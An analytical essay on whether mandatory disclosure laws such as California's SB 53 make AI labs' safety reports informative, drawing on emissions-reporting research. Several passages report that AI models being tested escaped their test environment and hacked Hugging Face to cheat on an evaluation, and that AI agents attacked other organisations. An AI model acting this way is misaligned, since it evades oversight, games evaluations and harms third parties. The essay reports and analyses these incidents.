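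This is good evidence that owners disliked disclosure, but it probably overstates the harm to the climate. For a plant with the sample's average output and emission rate, which emits about 1.2 million tons a year, a 7% cut is roughly 85,000 tons. Plants below the threshold each emit less than 25,000 tons a year, so it would take increases at many of them to cancel that cut. The company-wide result is also imprecise, because 93% of the observations come from companies with at least one plant in the program, which leaves few others for comparison. When Yang and colleagues removed the suspicious plants from the comparison group, the cut at reporting plants was still 6.4%.

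Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, advises legislators to make reporting rules cover as many facilities as possible, so that companies have fewer places to move their emissions.

Tomar (2023) found that other industrial sites in the program also responded, cutting their emissions by 7.9% after the figures came out, apparently because managers could compare their own site with similar ones. But Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the program improved their carbon intensity more than other companies did, without a corresponding improvement in total emissions.

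A published number can therefore improve even when the problem readers care about doesn't. Suppose a lab halves the share of its model's answers that are harmful, and use of the model triples. The lab can report a 50% improvement, even though people receive 50% more harmful answers than before.

### What volunteers did when everyone had to report

In 2013 the United Kingdom required companies incorporated there and listed on a major stock exchange to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio such as emissions per pound of sales. Some of these companies had been disclosing their emissions voluntarily for years, and the law took away whatever distinction that had given them.

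These volunteers responded by polluting less. In *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, Grewal compared 150 of them with 281 companies outside the UK that also disclosed voluntarily but weren't subject to the law. The British companies' emissions fell by 11.8% relative to the others. A comparison with British private companies, which the law didn't cover, showed a fall of about 20%, though only 45 private companies had usable data.

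Grewal's explanation is that the volunteers could now see how they compared with everyone else. Suppose ten companies volunteer, and one has the third-lowest emissions. If the law then adds another twenty, that company may rank fifteenth of thirty. Companies whose position worsened cut their emissions more afterwards, especially if they had already told investors that climate change threatened their reputation. Companies in high-emitting industries also made larger cuts, perhaps because they expected the government to tax or limit emissions.

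The rankings used total emissions, however, so a company that had disclosed voluntarily could fall in the rankings when smaller companies joined, even if those companies were no cleaner for their size. Readers of the new figures could correct for this because the law also required companies to report their emissions relative to their size.

The response of companies that had already disclosed voluntarily shows how a mandate to report measurements can replace the information carried by the choice to disclose. Publishing emissions no longer set a company apart, but having low emissions still could. Readers could tell a company that had cut its emissions by a tenth from one that hadn't, which was impossible while one of them published nothing.

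A company might also have made its emissions look lower by changing how it calculated them. Grewal excluded 46 British companies that had changed their reporting methods, and found similar cuts whether or not an outsider had checked the figures. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues avoided the problem in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021) by using the EU emissions trading system's verified data for individual sites, such as steel mills and power stations. They added up the emissions from each company's sites and found that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with listed companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in profit margins.

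More than two thirds of these British companies already took part in the CDP survey, and each site's emissions were already public. But finding a company's total meant tracing every site back to its owner. Downar and colleagues suggest that voluntary disclosure had stopped partway, and that the mandate forced the unraveling to continue.

The trading system covers only Europe, so British companies may have moved some emissions to other continents. Tan, Luo and Su compared countries in *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions* and found that mandatory disclosure also reduces emissions in companies' supply chains, which is evidence against the idea that companies just outsource their most polluting work.

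None of these studies directly measured what readers knew. A fall in emissions is indirect evidence that readers learned something from the disclosures, because a company that expected nobody to learn from its figures would have had little reason to improve them. Fear of a future carbon tax could also have led companies to cut emissions, though even then they would have been reacting to what they expected the government to do with the figures.

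### When companies describe themselves

In 2014 the EU passed a directive requiring large public-interest companies with more than 500 employees to report each year on the environment, their staff, human rights, corruption and board diversity, starting with the 2017 financial year. Companies had to cover their policies, main risks and results, but they could use any national or international reporting framework. The EU gave member states no guidance on enforcement. SB 53 gives labs similar freedom, though California's penalties for false statements are clearer.

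Researchers examined 497 of Europe's largest listed companies subject to the directive, to compare those that had started reporting before the duty applied with those that waited until it did. Under a strict definition of a report, 173 companies never published one, and 150 had been publishing them since at least 2012, so they had no earlier period to compare. After further exclusions, the main results come from 77 companies.

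| Change after a company began reporting | Started early (40 companies) | Waited for the duty (37 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the text | No significant change | Harder to read |
| Market value relative to assets (Tobin's Q) | No significant change | Down by about 0.26 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices of the shares | Down by 0.135 | Up by about 0.01 |

The gap between buying and selling prices tends to be wide when traders fear that others know more than they do. It narrowed for the companies that started reporting early, which suggests that their reports informed investors. The researchers say it widened for the companies that waited, but that increase was only about a twelfth as large as the early starters' decrease. A safer conclusion is that investors learned almost nothing from the mandatory reports.

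The researchers had also expected early starters to become more valuable, but only the fall in value at companies that waited matched their prediction. Investors may have learned something bad about those companies, which would mean the reports were informative. But then the price gap should have narrowed too, so it seems more likely that investors expected reporting to cost more than it was worth.

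The evidence on boilerplate is weaker than it looks, because the researchers treated hard-to-read text as a sign of boilerplate. Boilerplate can also be easy to read, as in "we take safety seriously", which is true of any firm. Nelson and Pritchard detected no connection between the readability of risk warnings and risk. Still, early starters wrote about the same subjects without their text becoming harder to read, so the subject alone can't explain the difference.

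The directive doesn't seem to have led to pooling, the worst result of a narrative mandate, in which every company pays for a report and none of the reports helps readers tell companies apart. The share prices and trading of the two groups moved differently. But the researchers didn't test whether early starters lost anything when the other companies began reporting, so the results can't show how much information was lost when the directive made reporting compulsory instead of a choice.

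Calling the early starters volunteers is also slightly misleading, since many began reporting because they knew the duty was coming. A company that complies early still reveals more about itself than one that waits. The same could happen in Illinois, where a lab could reveal something about itself to customers by hiring an auditor before its duty begins in 2028.

Voluntary disclosure can also produce boilerplate. In their research review *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019) note that 83% of companies registered with the SEC included some sustainability information in their filings, much of it voluntary. According to a reporting standards body, about half of the registered companies provided fairly generic text. Opponents of a mandate therefore can't attribute all later boilerplate to it.

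Christensen and colleagues stress that companies' own incentives strongly affect what they report under any rule. This fits the European results, where the companies least willing to report benefited least from reporting. It also helps explain why numerical disclosure worked better in Britain. A company that would rather reveal nothing can describe its environmental policy vaguely, but it has much less freedom in calculating its emissions.

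### Do investors value a common standard?

The EU has since adopted a stricter law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, and detailed common standards for it. These require narrative as well as numbers, but companies have to cover the same points in the same way.

Michelon (2026), in *Do investors value mandatory sustainability reporting standards?*, describes how share prices reacted to four events in the standards' development. Shares gained an average of 0.3% more than expected over three days, or about €17.8 million for the average company. The gains were larger for companies whose earlier reports had been poor, and where companies had reported on similar issues inconsistently. Companies with poor reports probably had the most work to do to comply, so their shares should have done worst if investors had been thinking mainly about costs. Their larger gains suggest that investors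 expected to learn something.

Companies with poor environmental records gained less, as did those whose reports looked better than their actual performance. This is consistent with investors expecting the standards to expose these companies.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Boungou and Dufau (2025), in *Shareholder wealth effects of corporate sustainability reporting regulations*, found that EU companies did worse on the stock market than companies in other rich countries when the EU adopted the directive and the standards. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* found that American companies exposed to the directive lost value around the main events leading to its passage. Investors may dislike a new reporting requirement but still prefer that, once it exists, every company follow the same standard. That would reconcile Michelon's results with the American losses,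 but not entirely with Boungou and Dufau's findings, which also cover the adoption of the standards. European shares may also have lagged for other reasons in those years, including the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The EU is now simplifying the standards, and the new version applies to financial years beginning in 2027 (EFRAG, *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*). EFRAG, which prepares the standards, found that most investors and financial institutions expected the simpler version to lower the quality of the information they receive, while the companies that write the reports were much more positive (ESG Today, *Most Investors Concerned Simplified EU Sustainability Reporting Standards will Reduce Information Quality*). Michelon also found that share prices fell when the EU weakened or delayed the standards, but advises caution about that result.

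A common standard can help even when much of the report is in words. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) cite evidence that compulsory climate reporting in New Zealand, which follows a shared international framework, improved the quality of disclosure. A shared structure also makes reports easier to check. EFRAG (2026) assessed 905 companies' statements for 2025, all of which outside assurers had reviewed, against the same 18 questions. It could not have done this if each company had chosen its own topics and definitions.

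### Few agreed units for danger

Downar and colleagues explain that emissions are unusually easy to report because companies can measure them physically, agreed definitions determine which emissions belong to which company, and an accepted formula combines different gases into a single total. Most social outcomes that companies report, such as fair treatment of workers, have no accepted measure, so outsiders can't easily verify them. AI safety reports have only some of the features that make emissions comparable.

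| What makes emissions comparable | Nearest equivalent in a safety report | Why it is harder |
|---|---|---|
| A physical quantity | The share of dangerous tasks a model completes | The result depends on which tasks the lab chose and how hard the testers tried |
| Agreed boundaries | A statement of which version the lab tested, with or without safeguards | Labs have often reported one version and not the other |
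| A formula for combining gases | None | Nobody knows how many successful cyberattacks are as bad as one step towards a virus |

If labs respond as European companies did, requiring them to describe their risk assessments will add little information about the labs that least want to report. Labs that already published serious results will probably continue, and the others will produce documents that comply with the law but are hard to learn from. Readers may still be able to tell the two groups apart, but only from the text of their disclosures.

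A mandate should add more when it covers things that can be counted. Even without a unit of danger, legislators can ask how many days a lab spent testing, how many outside experts took part, and which version of the model they tested. In the opening example, the number of days would have been enough for the hospital to tell the two labs apart. These figures measure effort, not safety, and a careless lab could stretch a weekend's work over two months. But it would have to lie or spend more to hide the difference, whereas it can call any amount of testing "extensive" without doing either. Standard formats for test results would reveal more, if labs and governments could agree on them.

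Labs may also move risk out of the public's sight, as power plant owners apparently did with emissions. They could keep a model just below SB 53's computing threshold or reserve a dangerous one for their own staff. Exempting what falls below a threshold matters more for AI than for carbon dioxide, because a small power plant can emit only a limited amount, while a model just below the threshold could be nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

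Kim and Lyon could expose the misleading registry reports because power companies also had to report their fuel use to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and a company's emissions can be worked out from the fuel it burns. No government collects comparable records of how labs test their models, and outsiders can't test a version of a model without safeguards unless the lab gives them access.

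## What labs have published since disclosure became law

SB 53 mostly requires descriptions, as did the European directive under which investors learned little from companies' narrative reports. In the law's first eleven months, one leading lab wrote a thinner safety framework to comply with it than the one it publishes voluntarily, which is roughly what opponents of mandates predicted. But labs also disclosed things no law required, including attacks carried out by their own models.

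### What the public sees and what only the state sees

The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large lab's framework to cover ten topics. These include how the lab decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The lab must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which gives labs a reason to copy one another. A lab has to address each topic but can choose what to promise, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

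A lab must summarize each new model's risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A lab that used none could previously leave this out, but now it must say so. This is one of the few places where the law replaces an omission with a fact that readers can compare across labs.

A lab must publish a report once it makes a model available to others, so the public gets no report on a model that is still in training or that only staff use. The lab sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of internal use, normally every three months.

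The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping control. A lab can therefore comply fully without disclosing that its chatbot sometimes encourages people to harm themselves.

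A lab may redact text to protect its own secrets, public safety or national security, if it justifies the redaction and keeps the removed text for five years. But the law requires only summaries, and a lab that leaves an awkward result out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to justify the omission. The omission could still violate the ban on false statements if it made the summary misleading.

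Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaches of their own frameworks. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith doesn't cover breaches of a framework. Smaller developers are also barred from lying about catastrophic risk, but the fines don't apply to them. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, a rate at which the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

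The other three sets of rules differ mainly in how much they add to this and who gets to read it.

| Rules | In force | What the public gets | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | More detailed frameworks, and 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days |
| Illinois | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | A framework, from 2028 | A yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
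| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office |

The EU's AI Office should learn much more than the public does. Kodama and Chen write that signatories must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and later explain its root cause. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out, and requires labs to defend their models against at least outside thieves who don't work for a government, insiders, and a model's own attempts to copy itself outside the lab.

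Signing the Code is voluntary, so a lab's choice to sign could in principle carry information about the lab. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed. Meta declined and must show its compliance with the AI Act another way. But a lab that refuses can expect more questions from the AI Office, so even a careless lab may find it easier to sign. xAI and Meta had almost the same score in the December 2025 AI Safety Index, even though only xAI had signed.

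### Disputes over what a framework requires

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required, which were meant to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and was relying on proxy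 tests.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for working autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Several safety researchers read the framework and found nothing ambiguous in it.

Outsiders could make this argument because OpenAI had published both its framework and a report on the model. The report's introduction mentions "activating associated safeguards", but Gallagher points out that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that these safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A customer who read only the introduction would have been more reassured than one who also read page 29.

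OpenAI had published documents like these before SB 53, but the law made the promises in them enforceable. Whether that improves future frameworks depends on how such disputes end. If a lab is penalized for breaking a clear promise but can avoid a penalty by arguing that a promise was ambiguous, its lawyers will prefer ambiguous promises, just as companies' lawyers reuse risk warnings that have survived in court. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

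Google had a similar dispute that month. It updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new risk evaluation after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for one, a spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed Deep Think was safe. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

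If so, the public used a new frontier model for a week before Google published a report on it. SB 53 requires the report on or before the release date, for a "substantially modified" model as well as a new one. But the law leaves each lab to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Google took about three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so a week would be an improvement, though two releases are too few to show a trend.

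In both cases, the lab itself decided that its stricter rule didn't apply, and outsiders could object only after the release. No independent body exists to decide this beforehand.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Although Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, it didn't submit its Responsible Scaling Policy, the detailed framework it had published for years. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, the new document is much thinner than the policy. It sorts risks into tiers but doesn't bind Anthropic to any particular safeguard when a model reaches a given tier. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a voluntary document.

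This is the clearest case of a lab writing its legal framework to meet only the minimum the law requires. If every lab did the same, readers could learn almost nothing from the legal frameworks about which labs were more careful. Anthropic can hardly have kept to the minimum because of the fine, which equals 26 minutes of its revenue. It may have been more worried about an investigation, or about the publicity if a state declared that a company known for safety had broken a safety law.

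Anthropic's decision to publish the voluntary policy still carries information, because no law requires it. Readers can distinguish a lab that publishes both documents from one that publishes only the compliance document. Splitting the document may also have preserved some promises, since a lab that is unsure whether it can keep an ambitious commitment might drop it if it had to appear in a document that the state can enforce.

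Gallagher is less forgiving, and argues that if the most safety-conscious company uses the law to minimize its commitments, others will follow. The objection is strongest on enforcement, because Anthropic can now break the detailed promises in its voluntary policy without a fine. This gap may be smaller than it seems, since the ban on false statements covers anything a lab claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. The statute also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling such risks, so the Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy is one too.

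Anthropic removed its pause pledge from its voluntary policy a month after SB 53 took effect, but competition explains the change better than the law does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened similar pledges without needing a legal document as cover.

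### How to tell whether reports are becoming alike

These episodes concern individual documents, so they can't show whether safety reports in general have become longer, vaguer or more similar since January. Nelson and Pritchard's resemblance score, based on the three-word runs two texts share, would be a natural way to measure the similarity.

A high score for safety reports wouldn't necessarily mean that labs had begun to hide behind boilerplate. Suppose two labs write reports of equal length, and a quarter of each consists of the same legal headings and definitions. If $N$ is the number of runs in each report, then

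$$\text{Resemblance} = \frac{0.25N}{2N - 0.25N} \approx 0.14$$

That is fourteen times the typical score for two companies' risk warnings, but three quarters of each report is still the lab's own. A better test would remove the material the law prescribes and compare the rest, particularly the results.

The February disputes allow a rougher comparison of how two labs handled a sharp rise in ability that might call for new precautions. OpenAI published its reasoning in the safety report, including the awkward admission on page 29, so critics could challenge it line by line. Google gave its reasons to a watchdog that asked, and changed its account between its first and second answers. Both labs were subject to the same law and said their models were safe, but a careful reader could learn more from OpenAI. Pooling hadn't happened by then, at least in the strong sense in which behaviour and text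 reveal nothing.

### Incidents that labs didn't have to report

The year's most important disclosure came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that AI models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that none of these events triggered California's law.

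The statute's definitions help explain why. A loss of control is reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. A cyberattack is reportable if it is a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which for property means damage above $1 billion. Even if nobody is hurt, labs must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An official might have tried to apply that clause to an escaped model, but a lab could easily dispute whether the risk was "materially" higher.

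Because these disclosures were voluntary, the public could have learned something from them about the labs that made them. How much depends on whether the labs could have kept quiet. Suppose a lab loses 2 units of reputation if it admits an incident and 5 if it is caught hiding one. However careless it is, the lab is better off admitting the incident whenever the chance of exposure is above 40%. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Because the victim already knew about the attack, exposure was close to certain, and OpenAI's decision to publish revealed little about its character.

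Anthropic and Meta may have had more choice about whether to disclose. But OpenAI's announcement had prompted reporters and officials to look for similar cases, which raised the chance of exposure for every lab. Disclosure spread from one lab to the next, somewhat as it does in Grossman's argument. But fear of discovery could have produced the same result even if readers hadn't treated silence as a bad sign.

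A lab can also disclose some incidents and withhold others. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists some of the incidents that were already public. AI agents had allegedly attacked a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups say that labs were by then investigating thousands of such events. Each of the three listed here involved an outside organisation that might have noticed. Nobody outside the labs knows how many incidents involved no outside organisation, so the number a lab discloses would be a poor measure of how often it loses control of its models.

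### Pausing work on a dangerous model

A lab that stops work loses time and money, so stopping is harder to fake than a document. Less than a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said that its new safeguards used a meaningful amount of computing power and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

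SB 53 did not require a pause, so OpenAI's pause went beyond the law's requirements unless the company's own framework called for it. If labs compete to prove themselves through such acts, the mandate has done less harm than its opponents feared, because the signal has moved from publishing a report to taking steps that require more sacrifice.

A sceptic could argue that a careless lab in the same position would also have paused. Suppose a pause costs the lab 2, and another escape would cost it 10 in lawsuits and lost customers. If the chance of an escape during continued work is 30%, the lab expects to lose 3 by carrying on, so it pauses out of self-interest. Before the Hugging Face attack, a lab might have put that chance at 5%, for an expected loss of only 0.5. Only a lab that cared about harm to other people would have paused then.

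Restraint is better evidence of a lab's care when it comes before a scandal than after one. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's pause in August, because Anthropic acted before the July hack showed everyone how much damage an escape could do. But Anthropic had other motives to consider, including the publicity that Sam Altman complained about. OpenAI is also the main source on what it gave up by pausing, and outsiders can't easily check how much work stopped or whether its researchers just moved to other projects.

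In the lawsuit, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing was under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI may rebut these allegations in court. If they are true, OpenAI's reassurances before July misled anyone who relied on them, and its later restraint is evidence of how it behaves after being caught.

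### OpenAI asks for a tougher law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, its global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen the law, making OpenAI the first major lab to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted labs to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

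Constantin notes that OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as a model doing something that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers what happened to Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that used somebody else's computers without reading anything confidential, or one that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. Labs also see monitoring results first, so the public would learn more only if the law required labs to report what they found to others besides the state's emergency office.

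Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who thinks the request may be partly sincere but could also protect OpenAI's lead. Large labs can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. The request could also help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it takes safety seriously after the hack.

Suppose monitoring costs a lab 3 to set up, and a rule requiring it of every lab would be worth 1 to each lab by slowing its rivals. A lab without monitoring would lose 2 from the rule and oppose it. Once the lab has paid for monitoring, it would gain 1 from the same rule and support it. OpenAI had just paid most of that setup cost. A lab can therefore start supporting a law without having become more careful, so its support is weak evidence of how careful it is.

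The suspicion that OpenAI wanted to burden small competitors is less convincing, because developers below SB 53's revenue threshold are exempt from its fuller duties. Unless an amendment also covered those developers, it would mostly bind OpenAI's wealthiest rivals. Two of them, Anthropic and Meta, had just disclosed breakouts of their own and presumably needed better monitoring anyway.

OpenAI's stated reason was that the recent incidents had shown the need for such protections and the importance of updating them. It also has an interest in consistent rules, because one set of duties is cheaper to meet than several. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes OpenAI's preference for "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the basis of a national standard.

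OpenAI's support for the law would be a stronger signal if the company accepted the law's burdens before the legislature imposed them. It could, for instance, publish the results of its own monitoring, including incidents that no victim had noticed. California's experience so far suggests that OpenAI is not this open. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If the state can prove this, OpenAI was publicly asking for stricter rules while resisting an inquiry into the events that prompted its request.

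### Who can check the reports?

California sued under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which lets the state ask a court to stop an activity that endangers the public. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still matter because the unfair competition law also covers business conduct that is illegal under other statutes. The advocacy groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They also had to use a law other than SB 53, because they can't sue for its penalties.

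The choice of statutes suggests that SB 53 wasn't an obvious tool for addressing the year's biggest safety failure. Officials learned about that failure from OpenAI's announcement and the press, then used subpoenas to seek more information. Fifteen states joined a coalition demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get a lab's records, hospitals and other customers are unlikely to discover what a published summary leaves out.

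The Carnegie report on SB 53, published six days before California filed its suit, is more hopeful. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and defend its basic approach, in which companies disclose and the government checks, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has argued that the law's lack of detailed rules is a strength for much the same reason. If officials had written exact testing standards in 2025, labs might now be reporting on dangers that no longer matter.

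But California's oversight is still weak. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that labs report enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. The statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it doesn't require any agency to routinely check whether a published framework is adequate or a risk summary is accurate. Gallagher wants independent verification but says that auditors alone wouldn't solve the problem. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little.

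Checking a claim about biological weapons or autonomous hacking requires specialists who could also work for a frontier lab. Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs, with one joining the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and Ball OpenAI. Three job changes are weak evidence about the wider market, but the state has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees.

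The law does give officials some help from inside the labs. Employees who manage these risks can report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, and large labs must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. An employee who knows which tests a lab skipped can be more useful to an investigator than more published text.

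The anonymized totals that California's Office of Emergency Services is due to report in January will count only incidents that meet the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. They may therefore omit the attack on Hugging Face and the breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The state could accurately report very few incidents for a year in which labs were allegedly investigating thousands.

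## Disclosure rules that keep the signal

A legislature can require labs to disclose some things and leave others to their judgment, and what it requires will affect what labs volunteer. Three economic models of this effect differ on whether a mandate increases or reduces voluntary disclosure.

### Compel the bad news, leave the good news voluntary

*Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure* (Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, 2021) starts from the model in which every firm pays the same amount to publish, and concludes that the law should compel firms to disclose only news below a certain threshold. Firms with excellent news will publish it anyway, and firms with middling news can stay silent.

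Suppose that of 100 labs, 20 are careless and worth 0 to customers, 50 are average and worth 5, and 30 are excellent and worth 9. A verifiable report costs 1. If only the excellent labs published, customers would value each silent lab at about 3.6. An average lab would get 4 by publishing, after paying for the report, so it publishes too, and 80 labs end up paying for reports. Now suppose a law requires only the careless labs to report. Any lab that stays silent must then be average, so average labs get 5 without publishing. The excellent labs still publish because they get 8 after paying for the report, compared with 5 if they stay silent. Customers can identify every lab's quality with or without the law, but the law reduces the number of reports from 80 to 50.

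Xue (2019), in *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement*, sets out the conditions in an earlier version of the model. The law is meant to save money on reports, so it helps only if publishing uses real resources. If a lab's loss from publishing were entirely a rival's gain, the best law would require full disclosure. Very bad firms must also be rarer than ordinary ones, because when quality is evenly spread, the best law requires no disclosure. Xue finds that the law should require more disclosure when firms' information is more precise, which is a reason to begin with dangers that labs know how to measure.

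California already requires labs to disclose some of the worst news in incident reports, but customers don't see the reports, so they can't treat a lab's silence as a sign that nothing went wrong.

### When labs can break the law

Xue assumes that every firm obeys. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, let firms break the law by hiding bad news, at the risk of a penalty. Their model can extend the earlier example of 200 labs, in which 100 have no results and the other 100 have results spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a law requires labs to publish any result below 0.3. The worse a hidden result is, the more likely inspectors are to catch the lab. A lab they catch must reveal its result and pay a fine equal to the amount by which customers had overvalued the lab.

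With that fine, a lab obeys only if it has at least a 50% chance of getting caught. Inspectors would catch the worst lab 60% of the time under weak enforcement and every time under strict enforcement.

| | No law | Weak enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that obey and publish a bad result | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Labs that hide a bad result and get caught | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Labs that volunteer a better result | 59 | 56 | 54 |
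| Value readers put on a silent lab | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

As bad results come out, silence looks less suspicious, so a lab at 0.45 that would have published without the law now keeps quiet. Stricter enforcement therefore discourages some voluntary disclosure. In this example the number of published results still rises, from 59 to 73. In Franke and Simons's own numerical version, that number falls as enforcement gets stricter, but so does the average error in firms' prices. Investors make smaller mistakes about low-value firms and firms with no information, and this outweighs their larger mistakes about the better firms that stop disclosing.

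This is another reason not to judge a law by counting voluntary reports.

### When a mandate encourages voluntary disclosure

Readers in both of these models know only what firms tell them. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) study investors who also have private information and trade on it, so a firm's share price partly reflects the truth even when the firm discloses nothing.

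As a rough illustration, suppose a lab is worth 9 and publishing costs it 2, so it would net 7 by publishing. Its customers have tried its model and been impressed, and they would pay 7.5 even if it published nothing, so it stays silent. Then a law gives customers some basic facts about every lab. They rely less on their own impressions and offer the silent lab only 6.5, so it publishes.

In the model, this effect dominates when disclosure is expensive and investors' private information is good. Public information can also encourage voluntary disclosure when investors don't know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Investors may then overprice a silent firm, and precise public information reduces the overpricing, which makes silence less attractive. An earlier version, *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021), predicts that a mandate will instead replace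 voluntary disclosure when publishing is cheap and firms almost certainly have the information.

Frontier labs may fit the first description, because detailed safety reports can help rivals, and many business customers test AI models themselves. But the economic model works through share trading, and a hospital choosing software doesn't set a market price. The economic model shows that a mandate need not discourage voluntary disclosure, but it doesn't predict how a mandate would affect AI labs.

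### A low floor with room above it

A law with a low minimum requires a few facts from every lab and leaves the rest voluntary. In the earlier example of 200 labs, 90 careful labs and 30 careless ones published voluntarily. If the same 120 labs now disclose more than the law requires, a reader who sees the extra material can still put the probability that a lab is careful at 75%. Readers now learn from a lab's choice to exceed the minimum what they used to learn from its choice to publish at all.

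Once a minimum exists, some labs may disclose no more than it requires. If only 60 careful labs and 10 careless ones go further, a reader who judges labs only by whether they exceed the minimum will label 75% of them correctly, down from 80%. The required facts then have to make up the difference.

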